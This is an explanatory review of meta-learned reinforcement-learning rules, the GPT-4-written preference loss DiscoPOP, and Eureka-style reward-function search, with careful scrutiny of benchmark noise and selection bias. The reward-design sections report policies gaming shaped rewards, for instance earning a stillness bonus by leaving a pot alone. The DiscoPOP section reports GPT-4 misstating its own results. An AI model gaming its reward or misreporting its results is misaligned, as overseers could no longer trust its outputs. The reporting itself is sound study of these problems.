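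Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested the released Disco103 on small tasks and also found that its rank depended on the task. In a version of Catch that never restarts, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, where 1 is perfect play. On Tracking, another continuing task, DQN led 0.96 to 0.73. On DeepSea, which tests whether an agent can find a rare reward, both reached about the same difficulty level.

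In one experiment, Luo reversed the effect of the actions halfway through training on Catch, so that agents had to relearn the game. Disco103's average score after the change was 0.52 higher than DQN's. But DQN learns from a store of past play, and this store held up to 100,000 steps, so DQN was still learning from all 87,000 steps played under the old controls. When Luo cut the store to the same size as Disco103's, DQN scored 0.09 higher than Disco103, and when Luo emptied it at the moment of the change, DQN scored 0.32 higher. In a second experiment, Luo moved the reward instead, and Disco103 kept a small lead of 0.07 with stores of equal size. DQN's default store size therefore produced most of Disco103's apparent advantage in both experiments.

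Luo also found that the meta-network's memory, which lasts for an agent's whole training run, may help the rule work across games. With this memory, agents learned Catch at all seven reward scales tested, from a thousandth to a thousand times the normal reward. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents learned well only at the normal scale and above. Scores vary enormously between games, so a rule that adjusts to their size needs less tuning by hand.

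Luo also tried the full version of Pong, but all 30 runs stayed close to the lowest possible score. After a million steps, the first layer of the agents' networks no longer responded to any of the test images. Luo attributes this to a problem with the setup, and a million steps is very little for Atari, so the failure is weak evidence against the published result. Neither Luo nor Gaspard attempted the original comparison at full length.

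### Networks, formulas and proposals from language models

DiscoRL's rule is a network that people can't read, so its developers had to study how it behaves. A formula would be easier to check, and a language model might find one with far fewer training runs. In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared these options on several components of reinforcement learning, including LPG and a learned optimizer called OPEN. For most components, they ran one search on a simulated four-legged robot and another on four simplified Atari games, then tested the results in other environments.

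They also tested distillation, which trains a new network or fits a formula to imitate the outputs of a network that a search already found. Distillation uses artificial inputs, so it requires no further play. The table gives their overall ratings.

| Method | Play needed | Search time | Speed in use | Readability | Handles complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
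| Copy in a network of the same size | None extra | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Copy in a smaller network | None extra | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Formula fitted to a network | None extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposals | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

Formulas did not transfer better than the networks they imitated, although Chen and colleagues had suggested in their work on Lion that they might. For the component that penalises large policy changes, the formula did about as well as the network. For optimizers with eight or more inputs, the formulas did much worse, and two of them produced invalid numbers in new environments. Goldie and colleagues did not try to turn LPG into a formula, because its 19 inputs over 20 time steps would have meant 380 variables. DiscoRL's rule has many more inputs than LPG, so a readable version would be even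 harder to obtain this way. Goldie and colleagues also did not search directly over formulas, as was done to find Lion, because testing each candidate would have required computationally intensive play.

Copying a network into another of the same size sometimes improved transfer slightly. For LPG, which had learned its rule in grid worlds, copies of both sizes scored higher on average on the simplified Atari games, but the same-size copy's improvement was within the margin of error. Copying failed for the version of OPEN that carries a memory throughout training. Distillation also can't fix a bad rule, because the copy learns the same mistakes.

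The language model did best on a simple optimizer whose inputs were the weight, the gradient and running averages of past gradients. Its proposals for this optimizer beat the other methods both in the environments used in the search and in new ones. For the version of OPEN with a memory, it proposed something very close to Adam, the standard optimizer it had started from. This proposal did better in new environments than the learned network, which had overfitted to the games used in its search. But most of that success came from Adam, and the language model's later attempts to use more of the inputs made the results much worse.

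Goldie and colleagues recommend language models when a component has a few understandable inputs and a good existing algorithm to start from. For rules with many inputs, they consider learned networks practically the only option. They did not use a language model for LPG, so they did not test whether one could write a complete update rule that matched a learned network. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) attempts that harder task by searching over complete update rules.

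## DiscoPOP: preference-tuning losses written by a language model

DiscoPOP is a loss for tuning language models on human preferences. GPT-4 wrote it during a search in which Lu and colleagues tried about 100 losses. A preference loss is much simpler than a complete reinforcement-learning rule, since it only has to turn one number per pair of answers into a penalty. Sakana AI, where two of the researchers worked, called the idea of using a language model to improve the training of language models LLM². In the published tests, DiscoPOP did about as well as or somewhat better than DPO, the usual preference loss. But two models that both used DPO differed from each other by about as much as DiscoPOP differed from DPO, and the loss with the highest score in the search did worse than DPO on the main follow-up test.

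### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Developers usually tune a language model on preferences after they have taught it to answer from examples. They keep a frozen copy as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train the policy $\pi_\theta$ to favour the answers that raters preferred. The older method first learns a reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise

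$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the difference in reward is therefore $\beta\rho$, with

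$$\rho=d(y_w)-d(y_l),\qquad d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $d(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since preference tuning began.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, a rater prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\beta\rho)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$. This removes the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

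Other losses replace the logarithm with a different function $f$ and minimise $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]$ over the preference pairs. Lu and colleagues searched for new choices of $f$. The table compares three existing ones, with $x=\beta\rho$.

| Loss | $f(x)$ | $x=-0.5$ | $x=0$ | $x=0.5$ | $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-x})$ | 0.974 | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.127 |
| IPO | $(x-1)^2$ | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
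| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-x)$ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6. Then $\rho$ is 10, and with $\beta=0.05$ the pair falls in the column for $\beta\rho=0.5$. As $\beta\rho$ increases, the DPO loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly. The SLiC loss stops falling at 1, and the IPO loss rises beyond 1. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) writes IPO with a target of ½ instead of 1, which is equivalent after rescaling $\beta$.

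### The search

GPT-4's first prompt contained the code and scores of four losses, DPO, SLiC, IPO and KTO. GPT-4 had to write functions that take the four log-probabilities in $\rho$ and return one loss per pair. Each function that passed the unit tests replaced DPO in an existing recipe for fine-tuning Gemma 7B, a Google model, on about 7,000 preference pairs. A run took half an hour on eight Nvidia A100 chips, so training 100 candidates took roughly 400 chip-hours, or about 17 chip-days. The search for Lion took some 3,000 chip-days, although on different chips.

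The search objective was the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10, and the final score averages the 160 grades, so changing one grade by one point changes the score by 0.00625. The starting scores of DPO (7.8875) and SLiC (7.88125) differ by exactly that amount.

The log of one run shows GPT-4 basing a proposal on such a small difference. It tried margins, mixtures of the DPO and SLiC losses, and a weighting borrowed from object detection. A loss that rescaled $\rho$ scored 7.869. A later loss was supposed to give more weight to recent examples, but its code only weighted each pair by its position in the batch. With two pairs per chip at a time, the weights were 0.9 and 1, so the loss was almost the same as DPO. It scored 7.872, a gain equivalent to raising a single grade by half a point. GPT-4 called this a slight improvement and built its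 next proposal on it, which scored 7.941, one of the best results in the search. Its reasoning was also wrong in places. For example, it wrote that its first attempt, which scored 7.709, had beaten SLiC and IPO, although the prompt listed both above 7.8.

The seven best losses mostly recombine known parts. Most blend DPO's loss with SLiC's or with an exponential, $e^{-\beta\rho}$, and differ in how they set the proportions. PADLL, which scored 7.941, is DPO's loss with half the weight on pairs that the policy orders wrongly relative to the reference model. Similarly, in Goldie and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, agents that started from working code often stayed close to it. They succeeded in 92.4% of attempts, compared with 75.4% for agents that started from empty functions.

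Lu and colleagues examined the loop more closely in their small CIFAR-10 study, where each run took far less compute. GPT-4 began with a smoothed version of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifying images, and tuned it. It then tried a squared error and combined the two, which improved accuracy again. When the researchers withheld the scores from GPT-4 in a separate test, its proposals were worse and improved less often. This is good evidence that the loop does more than reproduce losses from the literature. Changing the sampling temperature or the order of results in the prompt made little difference, averaged over three runs. The researchers did not repeat these checks for preference losses, where each score is noisier and takes more compute to obtain.

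### The DiscoPOP formula

GPT-4's name for the loss that became DiscoPOP was log ratio modulated loss, or LRML. It blends DPO's loss with the exponential:

$$f(\beta\rho)=\big(1-\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})+\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho},\qquad \tau=0.05$$

When $\rho$ is very negative, the weight $\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)$ is close to 0 and LRML is almost the same as DPO. When $\rho$ is large, the exponential part gets nearly all the weight, but the two parts are nearly equal there. LRML therefore differs from DPO mainly between these extremes, as these values for $\beta=0.05$ show.

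| $\rho$ | DPO | LRML |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| −5 | 0.826 | 0.829 |
| −2.37 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.44 | 0.658 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |
| 40 | 0.127 | 0.135 |

DPO's loss decreases throughout the table as $\rho$ increases. LRML's loss falls to a local minimum at $\rho=-2.37$, rises to a peak at $\rho=1.44$, then falls again, so it is non-convex, whereas DPO, IPO and SLiC are convex. LRML's loss rises between these points because weight shifts from DPO's loss to the exponential. Near $\rho=0$, the exponential is about 1 and DPO's loss is about 0.69, so this shift raises the total faster than either part falls.

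Training starts in the middle of this rise, because the policy and the reference model are identical at first and $\rho$ is 0 for every pair. Lu and colleagues describe the gradient there as negative, but their formula gives a slope of +0.039, compared with −0.025 for DPO. The first updates should therefore push the policy towards the rejected answers. Pairs probably still get past the peak at $\rho = 1.44$ because each update changes the probabilities of all answers, and $\rho$ adds up differences over every token of two long texts, so it can easily change by that much. Beyond the peak, the slope is negative, like DPO's, and up to about twice as steep.

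The researchers suggest that the dip could catch pairs with unreliable labels. In a test on film reviews, 1.35% of the training pairs fell between the minimum and the peak. The two reviews in these pairs differed by an average of 0.98 on a separate sentiment score, against 3.90 for all other pairs, so it was harder to tell which review was more positive. The other pairs form a large group with 92% of the data and a small one with 6%. The published table lists an average difference of 1.14 for the large group and 4.09 for the small one, but these figures fit the overall average of 3.86 only if they are swapped. In that case, the small group's reviews were nearly as alike as those in the dip. Such similar reviews would be hard to rank with any loss, so the finding is weak evidence that the dip helps.

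The constant $\tau$ was added after the search to correct how LRML handles $\beta$. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that the standard loss depends on $\beta$ and $\rho$ only through their product, so a developer can change the penalty without changing the shape of the loss. GPT-4's code for LRML computed the weight from $\rho$ alone, so changing $\beta$ would have changed the shape. Four of the other six losses had similar faults, and one left out $\beta$ altogether. The scores could not reveal the problem because every run in the search used $\beta=0.05$. Computing the weight from $\beta\rho/\tau$, with $\tau=0.05$, makes LRML depend only on the product and leaves the loss unchanged at $\beta=0.05$.

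### What happened outside the search

Lu and colleagues tested the seven best losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of single-turn instructions for which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers. They compared each tuned model with the base model before preference tuning and with GPT-4. In a third test, they retrained the base model with each loss to summarise Reddit posts and compared its summaries with human ones. The last three columns give win rates in per cent, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. The first four rows are existing losses, and "official DPO" is a published Hugging Face model trained with the same recipe.

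| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, against base model | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | Summaries, against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 63.34 | 12.81 | 82.82 |
| Official DPO | 7.810 | 59.88 | 14.73 | – |
| SLiC | 7.881 | 59.67 | 13.16 | 63.41 |
| KTO | 7.603 | 62.76 | 13.58 | 80.26 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 54.40 | 11.41 | 78.68 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 60.94 | 13.63 | 68.89 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 64.14 | 14.89 | 76.13 |
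| AQFL | 7.931 | 64.41 | 15.55 | 76.23 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 57.48 | 12.26 | 73.72 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 65.18 | 14.78 | 81.88 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 56.14 | 10.67 | 69.23 |

DBAQL, the top scorer in the search, beat DPO by 0.090 on MT-Bench, while LRML beat DPO by only 0.028. The two DPO models differ from each other by 0.078. If that difference is typical, a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.055, and the best of ten losses that were all exactly as good as DPO would beat DPO's average score by about 0.08 through selection bias. One pair of models gives only a crude estimate of noise, but it is enough to make DBAQL's lead unconvincing.

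The order changed almost completely on AlpacaEval. Against the base model, LRML, sixth on MT-Bench, came first, while DBAQL came last of the seven, nine points behind DPO. The rank correlation between the MT-Bench scores and these results, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.25. This is too weak to show that better MT-Bench scores predict worse results, because with seven items a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-4 gives +0.14. The seven losses were also the best of about 100, so their MT-Bench scores are very close together. MT-Bench could still be used to weed out bad losses, such as one that scored 6.425, but not to identify the best of the good ones.

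GPT-4 never received AlpacaEval scores. But Lu and colleagues gave LRML the name DiscoPOP after seeing how the seven losses did on the follow-up tests, and they cite its performance on those tests as a reason. LRML's AlpacaEval score is therefore the best of seven and also has selection bias. If they had chosen on MT-Bench results alone, they would have given the name to DBAQL. The seven as a group do give a fair comparison, because they were selected on MT-Bench results alone. Their average win rate against the base model is 60.4%, between the official DPO model's 59.9% and the other DPO model's 63.3%.

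LRML leads DPO by 1.84 points in that column, with standard errors of about 0.3. Those errors measure variation between test questions but not between training runs, and the two DPO models differ by 3.46 points, more than LRML's lead. Against GPT-4, the official DPO model nearly ties with LRML, at 14.73% and 14.78%. The paper's headline comparison, a rise from 11.23% to 13.21%, uses win rates without the length correction and the weaker of the two DPO models. The official model scored 11.99% on the same measure, and the standard errors are about 1 point.

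In another test, on preference pairs kept out of training, LRML was less accurate than DPO, SLiC and PADLL at ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one. A loss can still produce better answers while ranking pairs less accurately, so this result doesn't settle whether LRML is better, but it shows that whether LRML looks like an improvement depends on the test.

### New tasks and other values of β

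The summarisation test applied the losses to another task, using about 8,000 new training pairs. LRML scored slightly below DPO against human summaries and slightly above it against the base model (55.10% to 54.64%). AQFL, which had done well on AlpacaEval, scored well below DPO in both comparisons.

In the sentiment test, GPT-2, a model from 2019, had to continue the first few words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier, rather than GPT-4, scored the results. The researchers varied $\beta$ and compared the classifier's reward with the distance from the reference model. At $\beta$ values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, LRML got a higher reward than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. This is LRML's clearest advantage in the paper, though the model was very small and the task simple.

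LRML failed at more extreme values of $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, the model wrote mostly negative reviews. The formula suggests this is because the peak moves from 1.44 to 7.2, so a pair has to move much further against the slope before training pushes it the right way. With $\beta$ at 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and the model collapsed. At 2.5, the starting slope is about +2, fifty times as steep as in the search. Lu and colleagues suggest that clipping large gradients might prevent the collapse, and they attribute the failures to searching only with $\beta=0.05$. They recommend that future searches require every loss to multiply $\rho$ by $\beta$ before doing anything else with it.

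### Later work

The ranking of human-designed losses also varies between benchmarks. *AlphaPO* (2025) compares DPO with SimPO, a loss that needs no reference model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval (42.05 to 39.18) but slightly lower on Arena-Hard (32.8 to 34.1), another benchmark with a model as judge. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports that its own loss, DPOP, beats DPO, SimPO and a third loss on AlpacaEval, but it also ranks DPOP's settings by their AlpacaEval scores. The choice of LRML has the same weakness, except that its candidates came from a language model rather than a grid of settings. Neither paper's comparison includes DiscoPOP, so neither tests it independently.

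*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) learns a loss with adjustable parameters on MuJoCo, a simulator for robot movement, and then applies it to language models. Simulator runs take little compute, so a search can repeat them many times, but the loss has to transfer much further. The paper suggests combining its search with DiscoPOP's, since it changes a different part of the objective from the function $f$.

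In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for better reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. They started from GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that do better than the rest. Gemini 3 Pro proposed changes, and the system trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each one. Lu and colleagues returned only a score for each attempt, whereas this system also kept the training curves and a written analysis of why the attempt had worked or failed. The best of 63 variants raised a weighted average over six test sets from 47.8 to 52.5.

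About 3.3 of those 4.6 points come from one test, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, where the number of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13 out of 30 (26.7% to 43.3%). On two of the larger test sets, the best variant did slightly worse than GRPO. Xia and colleagues call these results held-out, but their search selected variants by the same weighted average, so the gain includes selection bias and needs confirming on problems that the search never scored.

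*EvoRank* (2026), which used a language model to improve search-engine ranking, recommends measuring the noise in the evaluation before starting the search. It then recommends checking with one hand-made candidate that real improvements can exceed that noise, and using a held-out test for the final judgment. For DiscoPOP, the first step could have been to train DPO five times with different seeds. At four chip-hours a run, that would have added about 5% to the compute used for training in the search.

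## Eureka and its successors: reward functions written as code

Eureka searches over reward functions by having a language model write each candidate as a short program. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots, and the resulting robots usually did at least as well as those trained on rewards written by human experts. Eureka keeps a standard learning rule, PPO, and searches for the reward, whereas DiscoRL kept each game's reward and searched for a learning rule. Newer versions reach higher scores, but in a 2026 comparison few of their refinements clearly helped, and some high-scoring robots moved in ways nobody would want.

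### Fitness and reward

Robot tasks often have a simple measure of success, such as the share of attempts in which two robot hands lift a pot to the right place. Training directly on this measure rarely works, because an untrained policy scores 0 on nearly every attempt, so the learning algorithm has no signal for which movements came closer. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, trained policies this way on ten tasks for a pair of simulated hands, and the policies succeeded in 1.4% of attempts on average. With the best reward functions from their search and the same training settings, the average was 91.8%.

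A shaped reward gives partial credit along the way, for example for moving the hands towards the handles. But a policy can collect partial credit without finishing the task, say by holding its hands near the handles for the whole attempt. Reward design therefore involves two scores. The policy trains on the reward $R$, and the designer judges the trained policy by its fitness $F$, such as the success rate. The search looks for

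$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(A_M(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible rewards and $A_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm $A$ produces in environment $M$ with reward $R$. Fitness is the search objective, and training a policy is the inner loop. How much reward the policy earns doesn't count towards a candidate's ranking. The best reward also depends on $A$, so a reward that works well with one algorithm or set of training settings may work badly with another.

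Singh and colleagues drew this distinction between reward and fitness in 2009, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh. Their candidate reward functions assigned a value to each combination of a few conditions, such as whether the agent was hungry or thirsty, and the researchers tried every candidate on a grid. In 2010, Niekum and colleagues evolved reward programs, which was more flexible but needed many training runs. AutoRL (2019) tuned reward components that people had defined, so it could find only rewards built from those components. Language models that write code made it practical to search over whole programs.

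### How Eureka writes and revises a reward

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot's state and actions, without any existing reward. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and Eureka trains a policy on each and measures the policy's fitness. Eureka then puts the best reward function back into the prompt with a "reward reflection", which lists the fitness and the value of each reward component at several points during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised reward functions. One search has five rounds, or 80 reward functions, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task.

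The reflection can help GPT-4 identify why a reward failed. A component that stays flat throughout training may be too weak for the policy to learn from, and one that is much larger than the others may mask their effect. When the prompt gave only the fitness, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single round of 32.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the revisions with a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In simplified form, the first version is:

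```
turn   = exp(-20 * rotation_error)
reach  = distance_from_object_to_nearest_fingertip
reward = turn + reach
```

After several revisions it becomes:

```
turn   = exp(-30 * rotation_error)
reach  = exp(-10 * distance_from_object_to_nearest_fingertip)
spin   = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0
reward = 0.5 * turn + 0.3 * reach - 0.2 * spin
```

GPT-4 has changed a constant, replaced a formula, and added a component and weights. As printed, the first version adds the distance between the fingers and the object to the reward, so the reward is higher when they are far apart. The new formula corrects this. The new penalty for spinning is also flawed, because it is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. It subtracts 0.12 from the reward at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at 1.5. A search that ranks reward functions by fitness can keep a fault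 like this as long as the trained policy scores well.

### Comparison with human rewards

The 2023 tests covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym, and 20 came from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark for two robot hands. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Their detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the Bi-DexHands tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The 83% figure therefore counts ties as wins.

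The comparison used training settings that suited the human rewards, but Eureka could choose from up to 400 candidates per task. When Ma and colleagues started some searches from the human reward, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. They suggest that experts know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. They also used Eureka to train a simulated hand to spin a pen. They first taught the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then fine-tuned it with the same reward on a sequence of spinning positions.

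Eureka's results depend strongly on the language model. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and added their own variant, R²E. The table gives mean scores on two Isaac Gym tasks: Ant, where a four-legged robot runs forward, and ShadowHand, where a hand turns an object.

| Reward written by | Ant | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 6.33 | 6.94 |
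| Eureka with Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 3.89 | 0.16 |
| Eureka with Qwen3-Max | 6.59 | 4.93 |
| Eureka with GPT-5.4 | 6.36 | 7.90 |
| R²E with Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 6.21 | 0.56 |
| R²E with Qwen3-Max | 7.26 | 8.96 |
| R²E with GPT-5.4 | 7.26 | 9.63 |

Eureka revises the best reward function from the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. R²E keeps the five best reward functions so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer invents new components, the Guardian makes careful adjustments to the best reward function, and the Evolver combines two good ones. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 proposals in the second round and none in the last.

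For the pot-lifting task, R²E's first reward included a bonus for keeping the pot still, which a policy could earn by leaving the pot alone. No policy from that round succeeded. The Explorer then gave the bonus only when the pot was near the target and added a second bonus for upward movement.

Chang and colleagues average results over six Isaac Gym tasks, on a scale where training on the sparse measure scores 0 and training on the human experts' reward scores 1. With Qwen3-Max, R²E averages 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. Much of the gain over the experts comes from one task, opening a cabinet drawer, where their reward does so badly that R²E scores 8.1. Without that task, the averages fall to 1.36 and 1.13, a much smaller improvement over the experts.

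### What the variants share

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, software that reproduces 14 methods for reward search as different settings of one loop. The loop generates rewards, checks the code, trains policies, evaluates them and selects what to revise. Most methods rank candidates with a score supplied by the benchmark. Others rely on people or on a vision-language model, which can judge images of the robot.

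The BIRD team compared six published methods on 21 robot tasks in four benchmarks, using Claude Opus 5 to write all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, had the highest average on three of the four benchmarks. None of the others consistently beat the rest. The sixth method, CARD, trained only four policies and did worse, but by less than the team expected given about a tenth of the training.

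The team then switched 30 design choices on or off in up to three of these methods, using nine tasks. Only four choices clearly helped:

- testing the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward;
- giving the language model summarised feedback;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- keeping the last four turns of the search in the prompt.

Neither feedback on each reward component, a central part of Eureka, nor showing the language model the environment's source code was among them. This doesn't refute the 28.6% drop that Ma and colleagues measured, since they used GPT-4 and different tasks. A stronger model may need less help. With 30 comparisons, one choice could also easily appear to help by luck.

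More rounds of revision bring diminishing returns. When the BIRD team gave Eureka a fixed budget of 16 rewards, results on seven of ten tasks were about the same whether it wrote all 16 at once or wrote one and revised it 15 times. On the other three, writing all 16 at once did worst. Chang and colleagues found larger gains from extra rounds. On a task in which two hands open a pen, for instance, R²E's success rate rose from 39% after one round to 90% after five, but it had generated 80 rewards by then, compared with 16 after the first round.

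Revising the rewards did not generally make them more like the ones supplied with the benchmarks. The BIRD team measured the distance between the two, ignoring differences that don't change the best behaviour. On ten robot-arm tasks, most methods started at a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and the distance rose slightly over five rounds. This distance had almost no correlation with the benchmark score, so a reward can train a policy well without resembling the benchmark's own.

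The same researchers also searched over the design of the search itself. They began with RDA, a method that uses a vision-language model as judge, and tried 24 configurations on four tasks. The last, ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1. They then made ERA-S by replacing the model's judgement with the benchmark's reward or success signal. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and they kept those places when the researchers removed the seven tasks used during development. The 0.21 gain is weaker evidence because it came from the tasks used to choose the configuration.

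### ARBO: an agent that plans its own search

Eureka and most of its successors use fixed rules to choose which earlier results go into the next prompt. In one such search with 128 rewards, Li and colleagues found that 79% never appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO, gives a language-model agent a folder containing every earlier reward with its score, training curves and error messages. The agent searches the folder with command-line tools, writes notes on what went wrong and decides which rewards to try next. Separate software trains the policies and records the scores, so the agent can't change the scores. On a fixed schedule, the agent starts from scratch in the first five rounds, and again for up to five rounds after 20 rounds without improvement.

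Every method used the language model MiniMax-M2.7 and could try 72 reward functions on walking tasks and 128 on hand, power-grid and traffic-light tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten Bi-DexHands tasks and the average across all ten.

| Method | Grasp and place | Stack blocks | Throw and catch | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal as reward | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
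| R\* | 33.9 | 35.2 | 0 | 64.0 |
| REvolve | 51.0 | 32.3 | 37.2 | 65.5 |
| RF-Agent | 36.6 | 17.0 | 56.0 | 70.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 33.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Eureka | 52.7 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 79.2 |
| ARBO | 98.4 | 81.2 | 60.3 | 91.8 |

Li and colleagues report that ARBO outperformed the average of the five other searches by 29.9%. Its lead over Eureka, the best of the five, was 16%, or 12.6 percentage points, and more than half of that came from grasping and stacking. ARBO's lead was largest on the power grid, where feedback is sparse. It gained slightly less than the other methods did on average on traffic lights, where the simulator reports delays at every step.

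ARBO reads about 177,000 tokens for each reward, compared with 3,900 for Eureka. The extra tokens may be worthwhile when training one hand policy takes from 23 minutes to more than two hours. The agent also needs a capable model, and two of the five that Li and colleagues tried performed poorly. In every test, removing the record of past results reduced performance more than removing the agent's notes.

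The ranking of older methods varies between papers. Eureka was the best of the methods ARBO was compared with, but it had the lowest average of the automated methods in Chang and colleagues' Isaac Gym tests. In the BIRD comparison, REvolve led the published methods. Different language models and settings may explain much of this. For instance, Li and colleagues ran Eureka in batches of four instead of 16, which gave it many more rounds of revision. Each paper that introduces a new method also ranks it first, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

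Meta's hyperagents go further than ARBO by also rewriting the code they use to improve themselves. On one task, writing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, their test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. The later rewards almost always made the robot jump, while a poor reward could leave it just standing upright. When the researchers kept the self-improvement code fixed, the agents improved little or not at all.

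### How the winning rewards were checked

The studies differ in how far they checked whether a winning score was luck.

| Study | Rewards per search | Score that ranked candidates | Score reported | Repetition behind the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 80 | Fitness | Same fitness measure | Winner retrained five times |
| R²E | 80 | Fitness | Same fitness measure | Winner tested on five seeds |
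| ARBO | 72 or 128 | Fitness with seed 0 | Best score from the search | None |
| BIRD comparison | 40 (CARD: 4) | Varies by method | Separate benchmark score on most suites | 5 or 10 whole searches per task |

Retraining in Eureka and R²E removes most of the luck due to the seed. Eureka's figures are still somewhat high because each run counts the best of ten checkpoints, although the human rewards had the same advantage. ARBO's 91.8% includes selection bias because it averages the highest scores found among up to 128 candidates per task, all with the same seed. The other methods had the same budget, so the comparison between methods should be more reliable than the absolute figures. Li and colleagues retrained the winners on five other seeds, but they used those runs for training curves, not the headline averages.

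Li and colleagues call the 16 scenarios in ARBO's power-grid test held-out, but the search ranked every candidate by its average score on them. The reported gain of 192.8% over the other methods' average was therefore measured on validation data.

The BIRD comparison provides stronger checks. It repeats whole searches, which shows how much results vary with the language model's proposals as well as with training. On the robot-arm benchmark, most supervised methods ranked rewards by the same success signal that the researchers later reported. On the other three benchmarks, the reported score was a separate measure, such as forward speed. ERA-U ranked second overall, ahead of all six published methods. It never received either score during its searches, so its high rank can't come from fitting the benchmark score directly.

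There is less evidence that a single reward works on another robot. The main Eureka, R²E and ARBO experiments ran a new search for each task, so they test the generality of the method rather than of any one reward. DrEureka (2024) extends Eureka to real robots. It asks for a reward that encourages smooth, stable motion, then finds how far physical quantities in the simulator can vary before the policy fails. A language model uses these limits to choose how much to vary the simulator during training, and the researchers compare the resulting policies on the real robot. So even with a good reward, the policy needs extra preparation to work outside the simulator.

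### When fitness is a poor measure

Testing with new seeds can't reveal a fault in the fitness measure itself, so two members of the BIRD team rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. Their judgements of whether the robot had completed the task had a rank correlation with the benchmark score of 0.78 for robot-arm tasks, 0.36 for robots that assist patients, and 0.26 for humanoids that walk or crawl.

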